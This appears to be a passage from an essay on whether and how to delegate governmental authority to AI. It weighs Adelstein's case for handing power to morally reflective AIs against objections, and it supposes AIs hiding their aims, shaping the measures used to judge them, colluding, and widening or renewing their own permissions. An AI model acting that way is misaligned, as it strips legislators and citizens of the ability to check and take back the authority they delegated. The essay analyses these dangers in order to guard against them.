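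People can sometimes judge an authority by its results without understanding its reasons, as most do with their doctor. Rost considers this the most promising basis for giving AI legitimate authority. But it works less well as the AI gains influence, because people can no longer tell what would have happened without it, and because the AI may shape the measures they use to judge it. This suggests giving AI authority first over tasks where it can't influence how people check its results, such as counting ballots that people can recount.

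### The case for handing over in time

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes the opposite view, that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, expects AI to become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough for a world where technology changes very quickly. He thinks the handover could happen lawfully, for instance by giving AIs political rights.

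Before that, he would require strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. He would also want them to be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want, and intelligent enough for the decisions at stake. They should first have made good decisions in low-stakes roles, such as running a company, and then gone through a period in which people made the important decisions in consultation with AI. He would therefore delegate in much the same order as the cautious writers, and he disagrees with them mainly about where delegation should end.

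He rejects leaving people with a permanent veto. Giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would make Carlsen play worse. But chess has agreed rules for deciding who won, and there are none for deciding whether parliament or an AI is right about taxing inheritances. A veto also protects people if the AI turns out to have the wrong aims, a danger that doesn't arise with Carlsen.

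A better argument for his view comes from history. Past societies accepted slavery and torture, and he doubts that consulting a wise AI would have corrected all their errors, because people are most likely to ignore the advice that would change them most. Our own society may be making similar mistakes. But people with those mistaken values would also choose and test the AI. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. If a slaveholding society had run such a test, it might well have failed an AI for opposing slavery.

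The method also assumes that AI can get moral questions right. In Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, a follow-up to his post, he puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AIs would probably come closer to the right answers than people even if they didn't reach them. He may be right, but a legislature would have to decide without knowing whether AIs could find the right answers.

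Readers of Adelstein's post on Forethought's site raised the danger of capture. One argued that states and companies can rewrite an AI's whole mind, so anyone who gained control of a governing AI would control every institution at once. Adelstein answered that he favours handing power only to AIs that are wise and virtuous, which an AI under a company's control presumably wouldn't be. The reader replied that a company could build a virtuous AI to win people's trust and take control afterwards.

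In the post, Adelstein proposes letting AIs from several developers govern only where they agree, with investigators checking that they don't collude. This would help against one dishonest company, but less against a government that could pressure all the developers.

He also disputes that leaving people in charge is the safer choice, because people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. However, people who keep power can still hand it to AI later, while people who hand it over can take it back only if the AI lets them or if they can still force it to. Adelstein would like a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention. Rost objects that the formal right to override an AI is of little use to people who no longer have the practical ability to do so.

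### Who can change the terms

That ability depends on the last function in the table, changing the terms of the delegation. An AI that could widen its own permissions, or decide whether to renew them, would have more authority than any statute gave it. This remains a problem if the AI only advises, because legislators who ask it whether to extend its mandate are consulting an interested party, or at least one whose developer has a contract at stake. They would do better to rely on auditors' samples and on cases that people decided without the system.

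A time limit makes it easier to take authority back. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note on who should govern the first project to build human-level AI, recommends an interim arrangement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years. It cites Intelsat, which countries set up to run communications satellites, as a precedent.

Suppose 45 members of a parliament of 100 want to continue a delegation to AI, 45 want to end it and ten abstain. The delegation continues if ending it requires a majority, but ends if continuing it requires one. The second rule puts the burden of persuasion on those who want AI to keep the power.

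A renewal deadline works only if parliament could let the AI system lapse. If nobody is left to do the work, members will vote to renew the system regardless of what they think of it, so a ministry would have to keep enough trained staff to take over. Who grants the renewal also matters. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades.
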